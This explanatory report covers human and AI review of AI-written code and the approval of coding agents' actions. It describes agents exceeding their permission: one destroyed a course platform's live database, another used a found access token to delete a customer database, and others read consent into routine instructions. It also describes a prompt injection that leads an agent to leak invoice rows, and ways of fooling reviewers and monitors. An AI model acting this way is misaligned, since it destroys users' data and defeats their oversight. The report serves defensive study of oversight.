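| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

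Sixty-five percent of respondents said they run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic in AI-written code, compared with 52 percent for human-written code. But respondents were less willing to treat a passing test as sufficient. Half kept the same standard for approval regardless of who wrote the code.

Missing context was the most common difficulty respondents described. Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 40 percent mentioned project knowledge or business rules that the AI lacked, and 29 percent mentioned code that looked right but wasn't. Unclear ownership was a leading reason to pause a review for 29 percent of respondents when the code was AI-written, and for 15 percent when it was human-written.

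These are self-reports, and the experiments suggest that practice is less strict. Most participants who missed a silent defect would presumably have said that they had thought the code through. Nobody else can inspect "my own reasoning", either. It becomes much stronger evidence when the reviewer writes down the cases and expected results, because a colleague can then see that refunds are missing.

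A reviewer with the stricter habit of blocking every uncertain change will also delay a lot of sound work, and the survey did not measure whether the blocked changes were faulty. Asking for one specific piece of evidence, such as the result of a partial refund, would often settle the doubt faster.

### Which defects deserve most attention

Older counts of defects in AI-written code are a poor guide to what a reviewer will find today. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of code written by people and by three earlier AI systems. The AI-written code was simpler, but it contained more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws. Those systems wrote isolated functions from a description, whereas a current agent can read the whole project, run the tests and revise its work.

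Scanning programs found the defects in that comparison, so a team's automated checks can look for the same defects before a person reads the code. Someone still has to act on the warnings. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7 percent of the issues scanners found in agents' changes were still in the latest version of the projects.

More recent evidence doesn't show that AI-written code is always worse. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that developers at one company who made AI-labelled changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The paper calls the bug-fix result suggestive because the study could not link a fix to the change that caused the bug.

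*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes that later led to bugs became less common over time, and suggests that better models and more experienced reviewers may be the reasons. Bugs in newer changes have also had less time to be found.

The best current evidence on what coding agents miss comes from *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 212 cases from 35 open-source projects in which one change introduced a defect and a later change fixed it. They then gave 11 AI models the original task without mentioning the defect. On average, the models completed the task in 60.7 percent of cases, but completed it and avoided the defect in only 14.8 percent. About three in four of the solutions that completed the task therefore failed the tests for the defect. The best model, Claude Opus 5,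 completed the task and avoided the defect in 24.5 percent of cases.

The researchers chose only tasks on which a person had already made a mistake, so this is not the defect rate of ordinary AI-written code, but it does show which kind of defect models miss. When Patel and colleagues described the defects to five of the models, those models fixed 91 percent of them, so they could usually write the repair but had not handled the case without being told about it. On average, the 11 models completed the task and avoided the defect in 12.5 percent of cases when the defect was silent, compared with 18.5 percent when it caused a visible error. When the defect was hard to repair, they did so in only 2.1 percent of cases.

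One task was to swap the order of two operations in a Python library. Users often supplied values through a *generator*, which a program can read only once. After the swap, the code read the values twice and got nothing the second time. All 11 models missed this bug, as had the person who wrote the original change, although the fix took one line. A reviewer who traced a single input through the new order would have had a fair chance of noticing it.

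Telling models to consider edge cases helped some and not others. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 18.4 to 31.6 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 17.0 to 13.7 percent. A reviewer therefore shouldn't skip edge cases just because the prompt mentioned them.

Reviewers should therefore give most of their attention to unstated cases that produce a wrong answer without an error. These include boundaries, duplicates, unusual ordering, old data and differences between users' set-ups. Most of the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* involved such cases, as does the flaw in the shop's reset links.

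*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 vulnerabilities in agent-written code that had passed its checks, and found that in 118 of them the agent had left out a security defence or built only part of one. In the other 52, the agent had added a new weakness while doing something else, including 10 cases in which it wrote a password or other secret directly into the code. Some of the new weaknesses were in configuration files, build scripts and test code, which reviewers may skip. A scanner can often find a stored password, but finding a missing permission check usually takes someone who knows who should have access.

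Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, argue that the risk depends on the task, not the model. They had three chatbots write nine office scripts and found largely the same weaknesses in all of them. Their evidence is thin. An AI tool reviewed the scripts with instructions to list at most five problems in each, and it listed 45, the maximum for nine scripts. The similar totals for the three chatbots may therefore reflect the limit more than the code.

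*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in real projects and found that, on several measures, quality differed more between agents than between agents and people. A team can learn what its own agent tends to get wrong by counting the defects of each type that reviewers and customers find. It should start a new count when it changes the model.

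## Using an AI reviewer alongside the human

A reviewer who follows all seven steps cannot review many changes in a day. Many teams therefore also have an AI model read each pull request, either a specialised review product or another copy of the model that wrote the code. How much this adds depends a good deal on whether the human or the AI reviews the change first.

With AI-first review, the AI's comments are already on certain lines when the second engineer opens the reset-link change. With human-first review, the engineer records their own findings before the review tool shows the AI's. With AI-only review, the model reads every change, lets most through and passes the rest to a person.

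| | Attention | Time | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | Drawn to the lines the AI marked | A full reading, plus checking the AI's comments | Weak, because the person starts from the AI's findings |
| Human-first | The person chooses where to look | A full reading, plus checking the AI's comments | Strong, until the person sees the AI's findings |
| AI-only | Limited to the changes the AI passes on | Large saving | None for the changes the AI lets through |

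### When the AI comments first

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on AI-first review, though it is already old. In it, 29 professional developers reviewed short Java and Python programs containing 48 planted faults, from duplicated code to logic errors. They did some reviews unaided and began others with a review by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4. For a third set, the researchers wrote a review listing every planted fault and presented it as the AI's work.

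Developers who began with ChatGPT's comments kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it had marked. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unaided reviewers. They reported more issues per review, 11.8 on average against 7.7, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of half the planted faults. ChatGPT missed a serious fault that made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal instead of base 16.

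The AI didn't save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without it and 56 minutes with it, though that difference could be due to chance. Even the review that listed every planted fault saved no time, apparently because developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

A rough calculation shows how many faults developers may have missed because of the marked lines. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted faults on average, and unaided developers found about 50 percent. If ChatGPT and the developers had missed faults independently, together they would have found 1 − 0.58 × 0.50, or 71 percent. Developers who started with ChatGPT's comments found 50 percent. Misses are never completely independent, so 71 percent is optimistic, but the developers seem to have added very few of the faults they could have found alone. This looks like automation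 bias, specifically errors of omission. Tufano and colleagues recommend running the AI review only after the person has finished, but they did not test that order, and their results come from only 24 reviews per condition.

Engineers may still like to have the AI go first. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar reviewed one pull request with an AI summary and comments at the start, and another with an assistant that answered only when asked. Participants generally preferred the AI to go first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study collected opinions and did not count the faults found, so it doesn't contradict the earlier experiment. The preference does reflect a real need, because reviewers new to the code have to learn how it works before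 they can judge a change to it. An AI system could explain the existing code at the start and list suspected faults later.

Showing AI output to reviewers also gives them more to check. Meta built a tool that reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts a code change to address it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials of the tool in late 2024. When reviewers could see the AI's patches, changes spent 5.5 percent longer in review. Reviewers explained that they felt obliged to check a patch before accepting the change, even though fixing the code was the author's job.

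Meta then collapsed the patches on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers had to click to read one, while authors still saw them in full. In this second trial, review time differed by 0.4 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Authors applied the patches about as often as before. The trials measured time and not defects, so they don't show whether the extra vetting had caught anything.

### What newer models have changed

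Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment with people and current models. In 2026, Rahman and colleagues were still calling for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written code. The newer experiments mostly test the AI reviewer by itself, and they show that it is much more capable than the one Tufano and colleagues used.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches passed the original tests, but 55 of them were wrong, which made those 55 silent defects. The models could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests, whereas ChatGPT in 2024 had received only the program and a one-sentence request. Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting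 that controls how much work it does before answering.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

The best detection rate was therefore 55 percent. Across all the settings, the models wrongly rejected 27 of the 315 correct patches they reviewed, about 9 percent. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the actual defect. This is useful work for a few cents. To their credit, Shen and colleagues still conclude that no setting makes a strong gate, even though the lead author's company makes software that puts an AI reviewer in front of every change.

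The true detection rate could be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so accepting them may have been reasonable. When Shen and colleagues excluded those patches, they could no longer show that high effort worked better than low effort.

In everyday use, programmers don't act on most of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted 16.6 percent of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5 percent of human reviewers'. The 89 percent in the earlier experiment counted AI comments left in a review, which takes no effort, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing the code. Nearly all the AI comments concerned defects or possible improvements, while human reviewers also asked questions, discussed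 testing and passed on knowledge.

AI and human reviewers also notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT suggested only 10 percent of the improvements that human reviewers had made for the same changes, but about 40 percent of the additional issues it raised were worthwhile. This is a good reason to use both, if someone has time to discard the other 60 percent.

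Adding an AI reviewer may not relieve an overloaded team. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those asked, 71 percent agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. But developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Developers may have turned to AI because their workloads were the heaviest, so this finding doesn't prove that AI review fails to help.

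Newman and colleagues recommend that authors work through an AI review before they submit a change. The author then deals with the AI's false alarms, and the human reviewer receives cleaner code with no marked lines to steer their attention.

### Letting the AI review alone

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The merge rate was 45.2 percent when only AI reviewers had commented and 68.4 percent when only people had. They conclude that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace people. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't show which review was better.

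A merge rate doesn't measure the quality of review. Approving every change would produce a rate of 100 percent, and catching faults can lower it. Pull requests also weren't randomly assigned to reviewers. AI reviewers often comment automatically, so a change that no maintainer cares about may collect only AI comments before someone closes it. Consistent with this, 20 percent of the AI-only pull requests were still open, compared with 10 percent of the human-only ones.

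The label "AI-only" is also misleading. The AI reviewers left comments but never formally approved or rejected anything, so they did not make the merge decision. Some of them were security scanners, and one scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that were closed without merging. Chowdhury and colleagues blame noisy comments for much of the abandonment, but they analysed comments only on those 98, and comments on the merged pull requests might have been just as noisy. A fair test would randomly assign similar changes to each kind of review and count the defects each one missed.

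Until someone runs that test, a calculation can at least indicate how much the result matters. In the earlier example, the human reviewer receives 940 changes, 40 of them faulty, and catches 40 percent of the faults. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 55 percent of the faulty changes and 9 percent of the sound ones, roughly as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, and the human recognises every real fault the AI points out.

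| Arrangement | Changes the person reads | Faults caught, of 40 | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 940 | 16 | 24 |
| AI-first, person only follows the AI's comments | 940 | 22 | 18 |
| AI-only, person reads what the AI flags | 103 | 22 | 18 |
| Human-first, misses unrelated | 940, then 103 again | 29 | 11 |

These rates come from different tasks, so the totals are only illustrative. Still, a person who reads all 940 changes but checks only what the AI flagged catches no more faults than someone who reads only the 103 flagged changes. The extra reading helps only if the person finds faults that the AI missed, which is the main argument for human-first review in the high-risk tier.

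When people review only the changes the AI flags, about a fifth of the changes they see are faulty, compared with 4 percent of the full queue, and it is easier to stay alert when errors are that common. However, nobody looks at the other 18 faulty changes unless the team also samples what the AI lets through. This arrangement therefore suits low-risk changes, as in Meta's RADAR system.

An AI reviewer told to be stricter could catch more faults, but it may also waste more of the person's time. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often.

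### Shared blind spots

The most favourable result in the table assumes that the person and the AI miss unrelated faults. People often make a similar assumption when they have one model check another. If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the faults, and their misses are unrelated, the share missed by both is m₁ × m₂. If they have the same blind spots, the second reviewer finds nothing new, even after repeated readings.

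*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author model and a reviewer model from the same family are close to that worst case, because they share their design, training data and training rewards. Without a specification, the reviewer model can only compare the code with itself. For example, a model that wrote the reset-link code without considering old links could easily overlook them in review. If the specification includes the words "including links we sent before the release", even a closely related model can check the code against them.

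The argument is sound in principle, but the overlap between models' errors has to be measured. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their combined findings, while reviews by different models shared 37 to 46 percent.

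In the main comparison, two reviews by fresh copies of Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. At least part of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 being the stronger reviewer, rather than from using two different models. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors by itself, and two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair.

Even the mixed pair tended to miss the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 (150 × (94/150) × (86/150)). If all of GPT-5.4's misses had been among Claude's, both would have missed 86. The actual overlap was about a third of the way from 54 to 86. Some of it may be due to errors that were hard for any reviewer.

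Song's figures are tentative. The comparison used one of Claude's better runs, and other runs of the mixed pair found as few as 45 percent of the errors. Song also used a program to match findings to planted errors and did not check the matches by hand.

A different model can also make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then had each model revise drafts without running them.

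| Who wrote the draft | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it repaired three and broke 13 that had been correct. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but the result was still slightly worse than Claude's own unreviewed work, at about twice the cost. A team should therefore consider whether the reviewing model is good at the task, as well as whether it differs from the model that wrote the draft. Letting an AI reviewer raise objections is also safer than letting it rewrite the code, because a person can dismiss a mistaken objection.

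### AI reviewers that trust their tools

AI reviewers, like human reviewers, can accept what a machine tells them. They often receive the output of scanners and other analysis programs, and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested what happens when that output is wrong. Liu and Gao asked AI models to judge whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and attached notes in the style of an analysis program. Some notes were true. Others falsely said that a missing safety check was present or that an existing check was missing. A careful reading of the function would expose either kind of false note.

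The models tended to accept the reassurances and investigate the warnings. Deepseek-chat detected 75 percent of the vulnerable functions with true notes but 64 percent with false reassurances. For two other models, the detection rate fell by 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model set-ups, and sometimes improved it because the model looked for the check and found it. The pattern varied, and neither kind of note had much effect on a few models that labelled almost everything vulnerable.

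The models could usually have spotted the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim, it refuted 76 percent of the false reassurances and 79 percent of the false warnings. In the ordinary audits, it disputed the notes in only 28 percent of its answers about false reassurances, compared with 80 percent for false warnings. Liu and Gao suggest that a warning gives the model something to look for, while a reassurance gives it a reason to move on. A person who sees that the AI reviewer had no comments might well move on too.

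Instructions to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the reassurances as claims to verify worked well at first, but on new functions the gain was smaller and no longer significant. Having the model judge the code before it saw the notes did little against false reassurances, so the machine equivalent of human-first review may be less useful.

The most successful remedy was a separate step in which the model checked each claim against the code and was then given a list of those that failed. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false reassurances from 54 to 66 percent. A second model gained half as much, which could be due to chance. Liu and Gao invented the false reassurances and tested the models on single functions, so real tools in whole projects may mislead models more or less often.

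Even without a scanner, the shop's coding agent could give false reassurance by writing "all reset links have an expiry time" in its pull request. An AI reviewer that reads this sentence first may never check the database. It is better to withhold the agent's description during the AI's main review, then ask in a separate step for the line of code or database query that proves each claim.

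## Approving an agent's action before it runs

While it works, a coding agent may install software, delete files, change a database or send a message. Many of these actions take effect at once, and an approval prompt lets a person stop them before they run. Review of a pull request can wait, because the request changes nothing until someone releases it.

The AI model inside an agent proposes a command to a surrounding program, the *harness*, which checks it against a set of rules. The harness then runs the command, refuses it, or shows someone an approval prompt. If the person allows the command, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. If the person denies it, the model usually tries another way to do the task. Many prompts also let the person allow all similar commands in future. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a single session.

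Suppose the shop wants to delete its old reset links. The agent writes a script and asks to try it on a copy of the customer database, and the engineer allows `python3 clean_links.py`. Twenty minutes later the agent asks to run the same command. Whether that is safe depends on which database the script now connects to. If the agent has since switched the connection to the live database, the command will delete links there, although the prompt shows the same text as before.

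### Harm that builds up over several steps

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with invoices. A user asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file would break the user's instruction, because it contains the invoice rows the agent copied several steps earlier.

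A person asked to approve an agent's action sees one step of a process they probably haven't followed, often while doing other work. They also can't try the action first, because they are deciding whether it should run. Someone reviewing finished code, by contrast, can see the whole change and run it before deciding.

Sometimes the command itself is hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. A script from a compromised package could read the user's passwords.

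### How an agent deleted a course platform

In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. The engineer in charge, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, writing as alexeyondata. He was using the agent to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and lists the ones it manages in a *state file*.

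Grigorev put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised against it. The state file was still on an old computer, and without it Terraform began creating duplicates of everything, as if nothing existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of new systems, stopped the process and told Claude to delete the duplicates.

While Claude was doing this, Grigorev copied the old state file across so that Claude could compare the two sets of systems. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's list now contained the real course platform. Claude then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let the command run. It deleted the database, which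 held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic backups.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake left the state file missing, which only produced duplicates. The deletion became possible later, when the old state file replaced the new one.

Before it acts, Terraform can list the systems it will delete, but Grigorev had left the agent to run the commands and had not reviewed or approved that list himself. An ordinary prompt to allow or deny `terraform destroy` would probably not have helped, because he had already seen the proposal and agreed with it. It would have been much harder to agree to a list that included the live database.

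Amazon's support staff found a copy of the backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it about a day later. Grigorev now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands personally. Other new safeguards, such as deletion protection on the database and a daily test that a backup can be restored, don't depend on anyone's attention.

### Four approval screens compared

A better screen might have shown Grigorev what the command would do. Hossain and colleagues tested this idea in a study published in November 2026. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided whether to allow each of 12 actions, six harmless and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions.

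The simplest screen briefly described the action. Another added the exact details of the command. A third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last screen contained the same facts as the log, but showed the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed action just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the instructions, but the reviewer could open the log entries that supported the statement.

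| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact command | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Stated consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

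The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the pooled counts, with a denied unsafe action as a hit and a denied harmless action as a false alarm. With the short description, the hit rate was 45 percent and the false-alarm rate 8.3 percent. With the stated consequence, they were 75.8 and 14.2 percent:

d′ (short description) = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.257

d′ (stated consequence) = 0.701 − (−1.073) = 1.774

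The rise in d′ means that people with the fuller screen were better at telling unsafe actions from harmless ones. They were also more willing to refuse actions, as the fall in the criterion c from 0.75 to 0.19 shows. If only the criterion had changed, with d′ still at 1.26, the hit rate would have risen from 45 to about 67 percent, but people would have refused about 21 percent of the harmless actions. Much of the fall in unsafe approvals could therefore have come from greater caution. With the better evidence, people refused fewer harmless actions than they would have through caution alone, and caught some unsafe actions they would otherwise have missed.

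Most of the improvement came from adding the exact command, the user's instructions and the log, which together cut unsafe approvals from 55.0 to 32.5 percent. The further gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the screen that stated it had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log screen, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where stating the consequence might have been most useful, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each screen. The one-sentence statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

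Half the actions in the study were unsafe. Unsafe actions are rare in normal use, so people would probably approve a larger share of them there.

The screens also contained only correct statements, so the effect of wrong ones on reviewers is unknown. In real use, a monitoring program would have to work out an action's consequence. Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately, and it detected 107 of 120 violations. In the other 13 cases, a reviewer might have seen a reassuring statement or a note that evidence was missing.

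In a study by Microsoft researchers, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people checked an agent's answers using a new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They found errors faster than with the old display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people had often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. Grigorev had made a similar judgement about `terraform destroy`.

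### Approving by habit

Even a good approval screen helps only if someone reads it. Users of Claude Code accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of an agent's commands if 97 percent were harmless.

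In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment, and at some point the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent of those who saw the command early in a session refused, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The testers knew nothing of their own was at risk, so engineers working on a live system might do better. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue would explain less of the fall. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing manual prompts with automated screening. Still, 13.6 percent is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous, and even the fresh testers missed most of them.

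*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how software practitioners respond to permission requests, based on interviews with 18 people and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent.

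People do seem to give risky requests more attention. In the survey, 76.6 percent said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible, but it works only when the risk is visible in the prompt, and neither the invoice email nor the shop's cleaning script would look unusual.

Many people eventually turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed.

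Users who approve fewer actions can still oversee an agent by interrupting it. Experienced users let Claude Code run on its own more often but also interrupt it more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting works if the user notices the problem in time and can undo what the agent has already done.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, though some described security flaws that had not yet caused harm. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action (a few reports involved both). Where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent of the losses were at least partly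 permanent.

People rarely report prompts that work, so these counts can't show how often prompts fail. They do suggest that prompting users more often would be a poor remedy, because it would give them another reason to switch prompts off and wouldn't make an uninformative prompt any clearer.

### A model in which more prompts make things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how additional prompts could reduce safety. The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches is:

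r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of prompts the reviewer has answered and C is the number they can handle before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions at first, 60 percent of them after 45 prompts, and 20 percent from 65 prompts on.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, each with a risk score from an AI model. Actions below a chosen score ran automatically, and the rest went to the simulated reviewer. Sending too few actions to the reviewer let dangerous ones run unseen, but sending too many tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

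| Prompts before tiring (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that the fatigue parameters are assumptions, not fitted to real people. The model's reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers began by catching about 17 percent. The model also doesn't let reviewers recover by taking a break. Two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, which is far from normal use. The table therefore doesn't justify setting an agent to ask for approval on 64 percent of its actions.

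If each harmless prompt leaves a reviewer slightly less attentive to the next one, even prompts with obvious answers make review less reliable. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. A team can reduce this risk by not requiring approval for actions that people nearly always approve and that could do little harm, such as reading a project's own files.

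### Alternatives to asking every time

Most products already combine approval prompts with other controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules in advance. The main alternatives to approval prompts require a person's judgement at different times.

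| Control | When a person decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Before the task, by setting limits | Damage inside the limits |
| Plan approval | Before the task, by reading the plan | Later steps that the plan didn't mention |
| Automated screening | When the screening program asks for help | Wrong guesses about what the user wanted |
| Rules written in advance | Before the task, by type of action | Rules that leave the decision for later |
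| Staged changes | After the work, before it becomes permanent | Effects that nobody can undo |

**A sandbox** restricts the files and networks that an agent's commands can reach. Its limits apply to every command, even if the agent has followed an attacker's instructions. But it doesn't stop actions within those limits that the user didn't want, and it can block legitimate work, such as running a test suite. Some products then ask the user again for approval, this time to run the failed command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind push users to disable the sandbox altogether. In the shop's case, it would be enough to give the agent the copy of the database and no password for the live one.

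In a related approach, Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until a person accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions. The user reviews the result once instead of making many small decisions, which is closer to reviewing a pull request. Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, still need a check beforehand.

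Cloud providers can also make deletion less final. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, describes another agent that found an access token on a computer and used it to delete a customer's database through Railway's API. The deletion took effect immediately, although deletions made on Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway has since added the same 48-hour period to its API.

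Users seem to give **plan approval** more thought than individual prompts. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented but only 3 percent of its permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. A plan also can't cover what the agent discovers later. The invoice agent's plan to send totals to the auditor would have looked fine, because the trouble began when the agent read the supplier's note. A long task may need another approval partway through, just before the agent does something it can't reverse. Grigorev needed to see a plan at that point, which Terraform would have computed from the state file then in use.

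**Automated screening** uses another AI model to judge each action. Anthropic's version runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check of whatever the fast one flags. It is given the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. Grigorev, by contrast, read the agent's explanation and found it persuasive.

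In Anthropic's experiment, the screening program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused six of the commands it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, an earlier version of the program wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, which is far less disruptive than asking a person to approve every command.

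The program did less well on real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17 percent of them. With only 52 such cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Agents can make the same mistake, and in October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which agents had read more permission into routine instructions than the instructions gave.

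Anthropic made screening the default for many users in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. That advice is reasonable if the person examines the change, but a user who would approve it out of habit is probably safer with the screening program.

### Rules that people write themselves

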